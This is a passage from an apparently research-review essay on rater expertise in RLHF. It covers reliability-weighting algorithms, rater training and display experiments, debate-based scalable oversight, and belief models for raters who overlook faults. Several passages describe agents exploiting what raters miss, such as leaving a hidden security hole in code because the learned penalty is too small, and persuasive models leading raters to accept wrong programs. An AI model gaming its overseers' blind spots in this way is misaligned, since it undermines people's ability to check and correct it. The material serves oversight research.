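Experts can also find flawed reasoning behind a correct final answer. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, paid specialists $250 an hour to check AI-written solutions to college-level exam questions. Software had already confirmed that one solution in each pair reached the right answer and the other didn't. The specialists found so much flawed reasoning behind the right answers that the researchers discarded 40 percent of the examples, which someone with only the answer key would have kept. The researchers didn't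 ask novices to do the same job, so it's unknown how many of these flaws a careful student would have noticed.

The evidence that experts can predict consequences is weaker. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), language processing researchers compared pairs of research ideas from their own field and predicted which would perform better on a set of benchmarks. They were right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance, while a language model trained for the task was right 64.4 percent of the time. In *Edustories* (2026), education experts read real classroom cases and predicted how a teacher's response had turned out. Individual experts were right in 57 to 64 percent of cases, and the best language model in 58 percent. The experts' most common mistake was to predict a short-term success where the response had failed. Both results suggest that someone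 can know a field well and still be a poor judge of what will work, though neither shows how novices would have done.

None of these studies measures how much experts gain from knowing better alternatives. Most ask about a single item or about two replies to the same question. When two replies share a starting point, the best possible result is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Chess would allow a direct test. Researchers could ask strong and weak players which of two game excerpts fell less short of the best possible play, and check their answers with a chess program. Some pairs would start from the same position and others from different ones. If the strong players' advantage in accuracy were larger when the starting positions differed, the extra advantage would probably come from knowing what had been possible.

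### Asking the right rater

If raters know different things, an algorithm can try to send each comparison to someone who understands it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) introduced this problem of choosing a rater to RLHF in *The Expertise Problem*. They gave each rater a number β that multiplies the score difference in the standard rule. When the difference is 2, a rater with a β of 1 prefers the better segment 88 percent of the time, and a rater with a β of 0.1 prefers it 55 percent of the time. Unlike earlier work, they let β also depend on the comparison, so one rater could be reliable about some kinds of behaviour and nearly random about others.

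One experiment used four simulated raters, each with a different speciality, on two tasks scored out of 1,000. When each comparison went to a random rater, the algorithm averaged 396 at balancing a pole on a cart and 259 at making a two-legged figure walk. When each went to the rater with the highest β, it averaged 756 and 890. Each average covers only five runs, and the pole results varied widely. No rater reliably judged comparisons that fell between specialities. Choosing pairs of similar segments raised the walking score slightly but lowered the pole score, possibly because the algorithm learns little from comparing similar segments.

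The experiment gave the algorithm each rater's true β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say isn't possible with real people. The β model also treats ignorance as random error, so a rater with a low β guesses more but is never more likely to choose the wrong answer than the right one. But someone who thinks ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners will consistently choose the dangerous reply.

### Working out who is reliable

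Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each rater's expertise from the answers themselves. Their method trains a language model to sort items into K categories, for example to label comments as toxic, neutral or healthy. It assumes that

P(rater gives a label) = β × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) / K

Here β runs from 0, for a rater who picks at random, to 1, for a rater who gives each label as often as the model predicts. The algorithm learns each rater's β together with the model, without being given any of these values at the start.

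Suppose the model currently gives a comment a 0.9 probability of being toxic and 0.05 for each of the two other labels, and a rater calls it healthy. If the rater's β is 0.9, the probability of that answer is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1/3, or about 0.08. If β is 0.1, the probability is about 0.31, because a random guess would produce that answer a third of the time.

The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the recorded answer more probable. The size of the adjustment depends on how much of the answer's probability comes from the model's part of the formula. For the rater with a β of 0.9, that share is 57 percent, so the adjustment is 57 percent of its usual size. For the rater with a β of 0.1, it is 2 percent, so the label has almost no effect. The algorithm also lowers the rater's β, because the model gave the label a probability below one in three, the chance of picking it at random. A probability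 above one in three would have raised β. Over many rounds, raters whose answers keep matching what the model has learned gain influence, and the rest lose it.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on labels from real crowd workers. With one label per Wikipedia comment, marking whether it was a personal attack, their mid-sized model reached 92.4 percent accuracy, compared with 84.7 percent for ordinary training. With several labels per comment, it reached 93.5 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for training on the majority vote. The method made no real difference on a dataset whose trained raters were all about equally good. The gains would probably be smaller in an ordinary pool of raters, because for these tests the researchers kept only the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels.

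In a simulated test on two-option questions about everyday physics, one rater was right 90 percent of the time and the other two were each right only 10 percent of the time. A large model was right 26 percent of the time after ordinary training and 76 percent with the new method. The formula alone can't explain this improvement. Two raters who are wrong nine times in ten are very consistent, so the formula would fit the answers better if it treated them as reliable and the good rater as guessing. The language model had probably learned enough physics beforehand to favor the good rater's answers. On a subject it hadn't already learned, it could have ended up favoring the two wrong raters.

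The same danger arises when an algorithm learns from comparisons. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each comparison has a true answer: the first reply, the second or a tie. For each true answer, they estimate how often each rater picks each of the three options, which captures habits such as calling everything a tie. Their algorithm estimates the true answers from everyone's votes, uses them to re-estimate each rater's habits, and repeats. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training, although an even split still gets half the maximum weight.

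If one doctor and four laypeople compare replies about drug interactions, and the laypeople all believe the same myth, this procedure will usually treat the myth as true and the doctor as unreliable. Mixing in some questions with known answers would help, because the procedure can then give more weight to a rater who does well on them, even if the others outvote that rater. But somebody has to know the answers, and the questions have to be similar enough to the real ones to test the same knowledge.

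## Can raters be given the knowledge they lack?

Researchers can supply some of the missing knowledge, and this changes raters' answers. Besides the driving videos and simulated outcomes already described, they have tried displaying the relevant numbers, training raters, rewording the question and showing alternatives. Displaying the numbers has a large effect, but software can calculate them only if the rater's goal is already known. Aids that developers could use in practice have weaker or less certain effects.

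### Fitting people to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues returned to the delivery-van game. They tried to change how people compare segments so that their answers would fit a chosen preference model, rather than looking for a model that fits people better.

As in the earlier van study, every participant learned the rewards and rules and practised before comparing pairs of segments, mostly three moves long. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or a group they steered towards a particular model, usually partial return or regret. All the groups learned the same rewards, so any difference between their answers should come from how people used those rewards to choose.

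The researchers measured fit by average loss, as in the earlier study, and by agreement, which is how often people's answers matched those of an imaginary rater who always picks the segment with the better score. The table shows agreement and whether the algorithm learned a good reward function more often from the steered group's answers than from the control group's.

| What the researchers changed | Intended score | Control group | Steered group | Good rewards more often? |
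|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Displayed the score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | No, less often |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
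| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Yes |
| Question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Yes |
| Question, random outcomes | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

### A number on the screen

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return while comparing segments. Another 43 saw each segment's regret, along with the best possible score from the start and the best still possible after the van's moves. The 42 people in the control group saw only the segments. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but both displays moved answers towards the intended model (p < 0.01 for each).

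In the first round of this experiment, the two segments in a pair started in different places, so a rater comparing them by regret needed to know the best achievable result from each start. People in the earlier van study gave that value only about half the weight that regret requires, perhaps because they didn't know it. When the display showed the value, agreement with regret rose by 20 percentage points, which suggests that not knowing it was part of the reason.

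But the display may also have led participants to focus on partial return. Participants who know the rewards can add up the rewards from three moves themselves, so the display told them almost nothing new, yet agreement with partial return still rose by 27 points.

About a quarter of the answers went against the displayed score. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers judging robot behaviour also saw each segment's return, and in some comparisons most of them still preferred the segment with the lower return. People evidently don't always accept a displayed score as the measure of what they want.

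The software needs the true reward function to calculate either number, and developers who had that function wouldn't need raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore present this experiment as a proof of concept.

### Teaching raters to calculate

The second experiment taught people, ten per group, to work out the score themselves. The partial-return group learned to calculate a "score so far" and practised on three segments with feedback. They then compared six pairs without guidance, studied a worked example, and compared twelve more pairs with feedback on each answer. The regret group had similar lessons about the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the best possible result from where the segment ends.

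That sum leaves out the value of the starting state. The researchers could omit it because both segments in every pair now started in the same state, so it cancelled out. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can learn to judge what was possible from two different starting states, which is the harder part of estimating regret.

Both kinds of training worked in the same game (p < 0.01), but the final question also changed. The control group said which path they preferred, while the trained groups said which path scored higher on the measure they had studied, so they were partly doing arithmetic. Afterwards, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagree) to 7 (always agree). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return, so many people in the partial-return group had given answers that conflicted with their own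 view of which path was better.

In a follow-up experiment, participants took the same lessons with the van and then moved to a spaceship game with different rewards. They learned the new rewards before making comparisons. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret made no difference.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue was the cause. The regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group and felt less able to work out the score. But their average rating for difficulty in focusing was 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), which doesn't suggest exhaustion. The cause may instead be that the best possible result is hard to find on an unfamiliar map, whereas adding up three rewards is as easy in the space setting as in the road setting.

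Training also had less room to improve agreement, because untrained people's preferences already matched regret 73 percent of the time. The researchers suggest teaching raters to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, but they haven't tested this.

Screening makes the training results harder to interpret. In the original game, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups for misunderstanding the task or failing an attention check, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The regret group's lessons about the best possible score may have helped people understand the game. If so, the table may understate the effect of the regret training, because it compares nearly everyone who received it with the better-informed half of those who didn't.

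### Changing only the question

The third experiment changed only the wording of the question, and each group had nine people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers hoped would encourage them to compare paths by partial return. A third group answered the question meant for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

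The question about immediate outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect. The question about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps again because the control group was already close to regret.

Luck affects the change in expected return but not regret. To distinguish the two measures, the researchers then added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the van is far from its destination and a bad one when it is close, regardless of where the van comes out. Ten people in each group compared segments in this version.

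One group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers had designed to favour the change in expected return. Their answers moved slightly but not significantly towards that score, and significantly towards regret, which the researchers hadn't intended. The question about decision-making had no significant effect in this version either.

Developers can easily change a question, but they can't predict a new wording's effect just by reading it. The researchers had proposed several wordings and voted on which was most likely to work. A developer would do better to test each wording on segments whose scores are already known.

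### Closer agreement, worse rewards

The training in partial return shows that raters' answers can fit the preference model better and still lead to worse reward functions. An algorithm that assumed partial return learned a good reward function less often from the trained raters than from the untrained control group.

The likely cause is the arbitrary constant that comparisons by partial return can't determine. Segments that end early help determine it, and the researchers had deliberately included suitable ones in the display experiment. For the training experiment, they generated most segments from random moves to make the data more realistic, and too few vans reached the destination. When they added 50 computer-generated comparisons, each with one van arriving early, the algorithm learned good rewards more often from every group's answers.

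The same algorithm had done well with answers from people trained in regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learned advantages and treated them as rewards. The untrained group's answers also followed regret more than partial return, so they may have helped in the same way.

The table also shows that in the spaceship game, the algorithm learned better rewards from people trained in regret, even though their answers fitted regret no better than the control group's. This improvement is harder to explain. It may be due to chance, because the researchers judged the improvements by comparing graphs, without a significance test.

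Small groups also weaken the tests of agreement. Those tests compared hundreds of answers, but each group in the training and question experiments had only nine or ten people, and one unusual person could supply 50 of the answers. The results come from simple grids, and the researchers had taught everyone the rewards. They show that people who know the goal and the rules can learn to compare by a particular score, at least in a familiar game. A rater who doesn't understand an agent's software would have to learn how it works before any of these lessons could help.

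### Pointing out what to look at

A rater may know everything relevant and still overlook part of it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot tells the rater which feature of the task it is unsure about. In one example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee. The owner wants the mug upright, low over the table, and away from the laptop and people. But when demonstrating the task, the owner concentrates on the laptop and pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people.

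The robot estimates from the demonstrations which features the owner controlled carefully and which they neglected. It also uses a language model to rule out irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its estimate for people, and assumes that the apple matters little. Then it picks the pair of paths whose comparison should be most informative, usually two that differ in their distance from people. It tells the owner that it is unsure about this distance and asks them to focus on it.

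The preference model has to change too. Merker and colleagues use the standard rule with

score = the sum, over features, of attention × weight × amount of the feature

Attention is zero for a feature that the rater ignores. Suppose path A keeps the mug one unit farther from a person than path B does, but two units closer to a laptop. Each unit of distance from the person is worth 2, and each unit from the laptop is worth 1.5. A rater who considers both features scores A 1 point lower than B and chooses A with probability 0.27. A rater who considers only the person scores A 2 points higher and chooses it with probability 0.88.

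The robot therefore needs to know whether the rater followed the instruction. Suppose it already has the right weight for the laptop. If the rater considers only the person but the robot assumes they considered both features, it will infer a weight of 5 for the person instead of 2. If the rater considers both but the robot assumes they ignored the laptop, it will infer a weight of −1 and conclude that the owner wants the coffee near people.

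Twelve people tested the method in a simulation of the mug task. Each tried it with and without the robot's corrected estimates, and with and without the message about what to focus on, answering ten comparisons for each of two tasks. The corrected estimates and the message both significantly improved the learned rewards, and each helped more when the other was present. The message also made the comparisons easier to answer and reduced participants' workload.

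The researchers told participants all four objectives and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. Real raters may disagree with the robot about what matters, and the robot may pick the wrong feature. Participants also didn't significantly prefer having the message. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without help.

Simulations suggest that this complaint is justified. When the owner had neglected one feature, the benefit of the message peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. Answers about people alone don't show how much distance from a person matters compared with distance from a laptop. Merker and colleagues propose directing raters' attention to more features as the robot learns, but haven't tested how people would respond.

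Separating a long text into parts can also help raters notice details. Crowd workers compared texts more accurately with *DxHF* (2025), an interface that breaks replies into individual claims, and people who were likely to be unsure benefited most. But the shopper still won't know whether a television has 8K resolution if the interface only isolates that claim.

### Showing what else could have happened

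Recordings show what a robot did but not what else it could have done. In *CHOP* (2026), raters see alternative paths drawn over the same view from the robot's camera, some made by rotating the recorded path to the left or right. They choose the safer or more suitable of two paths. Both paths start at the same point, so the value of that starting point cancels out of the comparison, but raters still have to imagine what each path would lead to, such as whether a pedestrian would step aside.

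*CRED* (2026) uses counterfactual reasoning to choose which paths to compare, without giving the rater extra information. In a study with 25 participants, it generally learned more accurate rewards than two other ways of choosing pairs, and people found its questions easier. A better choice of question can sometimes reduce what the rater needs to know.

Raters can also learn what is possible by seeing many behaviours at once. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes an interface that arranges an agent's behaviours by similarity in a chart and lets the rater compare whole groups of them. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts used it to train Hopper, the one-legged robot. The resulting policies had an average reward of 1,043, versus 648 when the same experts compared single pairs. With so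 few people, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Each group comparison also gives the algorithm more information, so the gain may have nothing to do with what the experts learned from the chart.

For software agents, researchers can replay part of a run and see how it might have continued. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly restarted coding agents from points along 47 failed runs and counted how often they succeeded. A sharp fall in the success rate from one point to the next shows where the agent went wrong.

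People and language models often miss that point when they only read the transcript. Four language-model judges picked the first mistake in each run. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the steps the judges picked, and the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall at 64 of them. A person with a software background did somewhat better, but the measured chance still didn't fall at five of the ten steps tested. The tests may have missed some small falls, since many of these estimates came from only 16 restarts on each side of a step.

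Shen and colleagues didn't show these success rates to raters, but showing them could help raters compare work that began from different starting points. Suppose one agent takes over a crashing program and raises its chance of success from 10 to 50 percent, while another takes over a nearly finished program and lowers its chance from 90 to 70 percent. A rater who saw these figures would know that the first agent did better work, even though the second program is still more likely to succeed. The figures measure what the agent would achieve, not the best possible result, so they are closer to the quantity Assmus and colleagues ask raters to estimate than they are to regret.

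The method needs a way to score every continuation. Shen and colleagues used automated tests, and restarted each failed run an average of 331 times. Where such tests exist, developers can train on the results directly and may not need raters. Without them, someone would have to judge hundreds of continuations to help a rater judge one run.

### Letting raters decline to answer

Raters who can't get the knowledge they need can at least avoid guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering options such as "unsure" or "cannot judge", tracking how often raters use them, and not penalising those who do. Frequent use may mean that an item is ambiguous or the instructions are unclear.

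Being unable to tell which option is better is different from judging them equally good. A tie is evidence that the gap between two scores is small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that people comparing chatbots called a median of 11.4 percent of comparisons ties, and 21.1 percent when the two models were closely matched. But if a rater can't tell which of two programs contains a serious fault, the gap may be very large, and an algorithm that records the answer as a tie will learn that the fault hardly matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discard "can't tell" answers and keep ties.

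People can be good at recognising when they can't see a difference. In *DAPPER* (2025), participants judged which of two robot behaviours was closer to a target posture. They called about 60 percent of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, and when they chose one, they were right more than 80 percent of the time at every level of similarity.

But people with false beliefs often don't feel unsure, like the novices who couldn't recognise AI-written articles. Suppose 100 raters compare two programs, and only ten notice a hidden fault in the more polished one. If the other 90 all decline to answer, every remaining answer is correct. If only half of them decline and the rest choose the polished program, 45 of the 55 remaining answers are wrong.

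Discarding refusals also changes which comparisons the algorithm learns from. In data from *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026), ten people sorted 2,999 consumer complaints by type of product and could decline to label any of them. They labelled 97 percent of the complaints that a model found easiest to classify but only 83 percent of the hardest. The algorithm therefore gets the fewest labels where it most needs them. The share of complaints each person labelled ranged from 75 to 97 percent, so people who are more willing to answer have more influence on the result, whether or not they know more.

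After training, raters may choose "can't tell" less often because they know more, or only because they have a rule to apply. In the van game, the control group chose it 27 times in 500 comparisons, the regret group 9 times and the partial-return group 3 times. Yet members of the partial-return group were the least convinced that their rule picked the better path.

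## Can people compare the behaviour of agents that know more than they do?

People can compare results they couldn't have produced themselves, as long as they can check them. They have much more trouble comparing unfinished work, because they have to predict what it will lead to. Once an agent finds better courses of action than anybody knows, no rater can supply the optimal value.

On the floor that forms a loop, the door is three steps away through a side passage and seven steps away the other way. In the earlier example, one rater had missed the passage, and a better-informed rater could have pointed it out. If only the robot has found the passage, every rater thinks the best possible result is −7, and asking more raters doesn't help.

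A rater who watches the robot go through the passage to the door sees a return of −3 and calculates a regret of −7 − (−3) = −4. Regret can't be negative, so the rater learns that they were wrong about what was possible. But if the clip stops after one step into the passage, a rater who thinks the passage is a dead end expects the robot to come back out and go the long way round, for a total of −9. They expect a robot that sets off on the long route to total −7, so they prefer that robot with a probability of 0.88. A rater who knew that the passage led to the door would prefer the robot in the passage with the same probability.

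### When checking is easier than doing

The best reply to this difficulty is that checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 attempts, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A rater comparing two finished results for the same task also doesn't need to know the best possible result.

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case where people can judge the work of an agent that knows more than they do. The checking software applies fixed rules to every step, so a person can trust a proof that they couldn't follow, let alone find. They still have to read the statement being proved and make sure it means what they intended. A finished chess game is nearly as easy to judge, since anyone who knows the rules can see who won without understanding why.

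A strong chess program may give up its queen for an attack that wins fifteen moves later. A club player who sees only a mid-game excerpt with the sacrifice, and not the attack that follows, may well call it a blunder.

Raters can't judge long plans, or advice with late effects, by their results for years. Someone comparing two pension plans would have to wait decades for a result, and would then learn only how the chosen plan turned out. Some faults are also easier to make than to find. A single line can open a security hole in a program, and a reviewer may need days to notice it. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, raters could run the code themselves but still accepted many wrong programs.

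### A physics exam and its answer key

Checking an answer against a known solution also depends on that solution being right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialities would take much longer. The researchers don't believe any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

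They asked experts for problems whose answers were easy to verify and hard to guess. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of the parameters. These contributors only had to adapt their own work, while an agent had to find the paper, reconstruct the calculation and adapt it without help.

Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, and a language model judging whether two formulas matched would have made errors, so Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers. For example, one problem concerns the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. The researchers specified the axion's mass and speed and the properties of the solid, then graded the resulting numbers.

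OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 98 percent of the answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. After the final runs, an automated analysis found that the wording of two problems allowed more than one convention, so the grading key allows for the different conventions the agents chose.

Errors in an answer key matter more as the agent improves. Suppose the key is wrong for 4 problems in 100, and the agent's mistakes are independent of the key's. If the agent solves 60 percent of the problems, about 6 percent of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If it solves 98 percent, about two thirds are. If the better agent were trained on that key, most of its penalties would be for correct answers. Expert re-grading has revealed broken evaluations in physics, according to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026).

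An expert can fix much of this with little work by rechecking only the answers on which the agent and the key disagree, which are few when the agent is this good. This won't catch errors that the agent and the key share, which are possible among the 50 physics problems because some contributors used AI tools when solving their own problems.

Chandra and colleagues also point out that little of physics has this form. Physicists have to construct theories, ask the right questions about them, and turn those questions into concrete calculations. They get an answer that somebody can check only late in this process. A rater comparing two proposed theories, or two possible questions to ask, has no answer key.

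### Judges who lack what the AI knows

When raters can't check an answer alone, another AI might help them. Researchers can test this by deliberately creating a gap in knowledge. They choose questions whose answers they know, give the questions to people who lack the text or skill needed to answer them, and measure whether the AI's help makes those people more accurate.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested people on exam questions from many subjects and on questions about long stories they had little time to read. Participants could chat with a language model that was often wrong. They did better with the model than without it, and better than the model did alone, so they must have caught some of its mistakes.

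An adviser can also mislead. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people who had read a story to persuade judges who hadn't. In a *consultancy*, one adviser argued for an answer that was correct only half the time. In a *debate*, two advisers argued for opposing answers. Judges were right 74 percent of the time after a consultancy and 84 percent of the time after a debate. The study also compared human advisers with AI ones, and found evidence that more skilled advisers made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

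In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated about a text that the human judges hadn't seen. The judges were right 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent of the time after a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth, whereas Wen and colleagues found the reverse with a single persuasive model. Having an opponent probably makes the difference, because a debater defending a false answer has to leave something out, and the opponent can quote it.

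But these judges would have understood the text if they had been able to read it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as both debaters and judges. When the judge lacked a text that the debaters had, it did better with debate than when it answered without help. When everyone had the same information and the judge was merely the weaker model, the results were mixed. That second situation is closer to the one raters will face with very capable agents. A debater can settle an argument about a story by quoting a sentence from it, but if two physicists disagree about one line of a calculation, quoting the line doesn't help a judge who can't follow the calculation.

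### Allowing for what the rater misses

An algorithm could instead correct for what raters miss. Earlier work on partial observability by Leon Lang and colleagues required the probability a rater assigns to every possible run. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Patrick Forré replace those probabilities with *features*, high-level properties such as "this program has a security hole". This also covers raters who see everything but are still wrong, for example because they can't tell whether a proof is correct.

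Each feature has a strength, which measures how far it is present, and a weight, which measures how much the rater likes it. The model is

true return = the sum, over features, of true strength × weight

rater's score = the sum, over features, of believed strength × weight

The weights are the same in both lines because the rater knows what they want and is wrong only about what the environment contains. The algorithm is given the true and believed strengths and has to infer the weights.

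In a three-feature version of one of their examples, a rater cares whether a program works (worth 5), how simple it is (worth 2 per unit) and whether it has a security hole (worth −10). The rater overlooks a security hole in program C but notices one in program D.

| Program | True strengths (works, simple, hole) | Strengths the rater believes | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 5 |
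| B | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 7 |
| C | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 5 |
| D | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | −5 |

Suppose the rater judges only A, B and C. An algorithm that assumes the rater notices everything would infer that holes don't matter, because C has a hole and scores as well as A. An algorithm that accounts for the rater's beliefs avoids this mistake, but it has no evidence about holes, so a reward of 10 for a hole would fit the scores as well as a penalty of 10. The same kind of ambiguity arose when raters couldn't tell which files an assistant had deleted.

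Program D resolves the ambiguity. The rater believes that D differs from A only in having a hole, and scores it 10 points lower, so a hole is worth −10. The algorithm can then value C at −5, although the rater gave it 5. The algorithm can also value a program that is simple, works and has a hidden hole, even if nobody has judged such a program. The program's strengths are those of D plus those of B minus those the rater sees in A, so its return is −5 + 7 − 5 = −3.

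The algorithm that assumes the rater notices everything does worse with the same four scores. It has to fit scores of 5 and −5 to C and D, which have identical true strengths, and the best compromise by least squares is a penalty of 5 for a hole. An agent trained on that penalty would leave a hole in a program to make it three units simpler, gaining 6 points and losing 5. The change is a net loss of 4 points by the rater's own values.

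Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the rater's scores leave no ambiguity about the true returns. They prove that a model is complete if, for every possible run s, there are numbers Z for which

λ(s) = the sum, over everything o that the rater judges, of Z(s, o) × ε(o)

Here λ(s) is the list of true strengths in the run and ε(o) is the list of strengths the rater believes o has. For example, the numbers are 1, 1 and −1 in the calculation with D, B and A. Applying the same numbers to the rater's scores gives the true return.

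For raters of very capable agents, this condition is more lenient than it may look. They can be wrong about most programs, and they don't need to know the best possible program or judge the agent's cleverest work correctly. But they have to recognise each kind of fault at least some of the time. If an agent produces a kind of fault that no rater ever recognises, the scores contain no information about how bad it is.

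What developers already know can replace some of the missing evidence. In Lang and Forré's example of stories for a child, four features normally require four stories, but three are enough if developers know that scariness and moral lessons have opposite weights.

Most of the theory assumes that raters give numerical scores, though an appendix covers choices between options in a special case. Comparisons would show only differences between options, so in the table they would reveal the weights for simplicity and for holes but not for working, since all four programs work.

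### Covering a belief nobody has written down

Nobody has a list of the features a rater has in mind, so Lang and Forré ask when a different list can be used instead. One belief model *covers* another if, for any weights the rater might have in the second, some weights in the first give the same true returns and the same scores. If a model is complete and covers the rater's true model, any weights in it that reproduce the rater's scores give the true returns.

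Suppose the algorithm distinguishes holes that leak passwords from holes that let an attacker crash the program, while the rater doesn't. The algorithm's model covers the rater's, because it can give both kinds a weight of −10, but the algorithm needs more evidence to learn the weights. If the hole in D leaks passwords, the four scores give no information about crashing holes, so the rater also has to judge a program with an obvious crashing hole. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

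They suggest using the internal activity of a capable language model as a very rich list of features. Interpretability researchers have found that simple linear formulas can extract many human concepts from this activity, which is the kind of translation that covering requires.

Representing what the rater believes is harder, because the model has to miss whatever the rater misses. When the rater's only handicap is a restricted view, developers could give the model the same view. When the rater lacks skill, developers could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A prompt may change only what the model writes, since other research shows that a model's internal activity can sometimes reveal the truth even when its output is false. An earlier version may also miss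 different things than a person would.

The proposal is only theoretical so far. To test it, researchers could plant obvious and subtle faults in a set of programs, then ask raters to compare the programs and report the faults they noticed. These reports would show whether the simulated beliefs match the raters' actual beliefs. The researchers could then use the same comparisons to train one agent with ordinary RLHF and another with the belief model, and count the subtle faults in each agent's code.

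### When experts barely agree

Unlike planted faults, research plans usually have no known answer, because judging one means predicting what it will lead to. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well language models predict which of two plans for AI safety research an experienced researcher will prefer.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

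Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone in the other pair 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards it matched 49 percent of the time. Only the preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about matched more often, at 59 percent before discussion and 68 percent after. Each of those figures rests on fewer than 80 comparisons, so it's unclear how much the discussions contributed. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

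The researchers could have known something about which proposals were better despite their low agreement. If each proposal pair has a better member and the researchers' errors are independent, agreement of 53 percent means that each researcher is right about 62 percent of the time. A majority vote of 25 such researchers would be right about 90 percent of the time. But researchers from one small field, who have read the same papers, probably share many errors that a vote can't remove.

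For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77 percent of these preferences. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent, and almost all the others were within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

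The failure occurred partly because the models dwelt on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told both researchers and models not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' performance on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

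The researchers may also have had too little opportunity to judge the proposals well. They spent about ten minutes on each one, including the discussion, and a reader who commented on *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures what experts prefer. A model could disagree with the experts because its judgement is worse than theirs or because it is better. Scoring predictions against measured results avoids this problem. The earlier test of language processing ideas did this, and a trained model beat experts from the field. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor measure of a model that predicts results better than they do.

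### Do AI raters fill the gap or share it?

An AI rater helps only where it notices what people miss. Suppose a human reviewer misses 30 percent of the serious faults in a set of programs, and an AI rater misses 20 percent. Together they miss 6 percent of the faults if their misses are independent, but 20 percent if the AI rater misses only faults that the reviewer also misses.

Training an AI rater to agree with people tends to increase this overlap. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Existing AI judges agreed only weakly with these ratings. A fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27 percent better than the leading models and matched the consistency of human peer reviewers.

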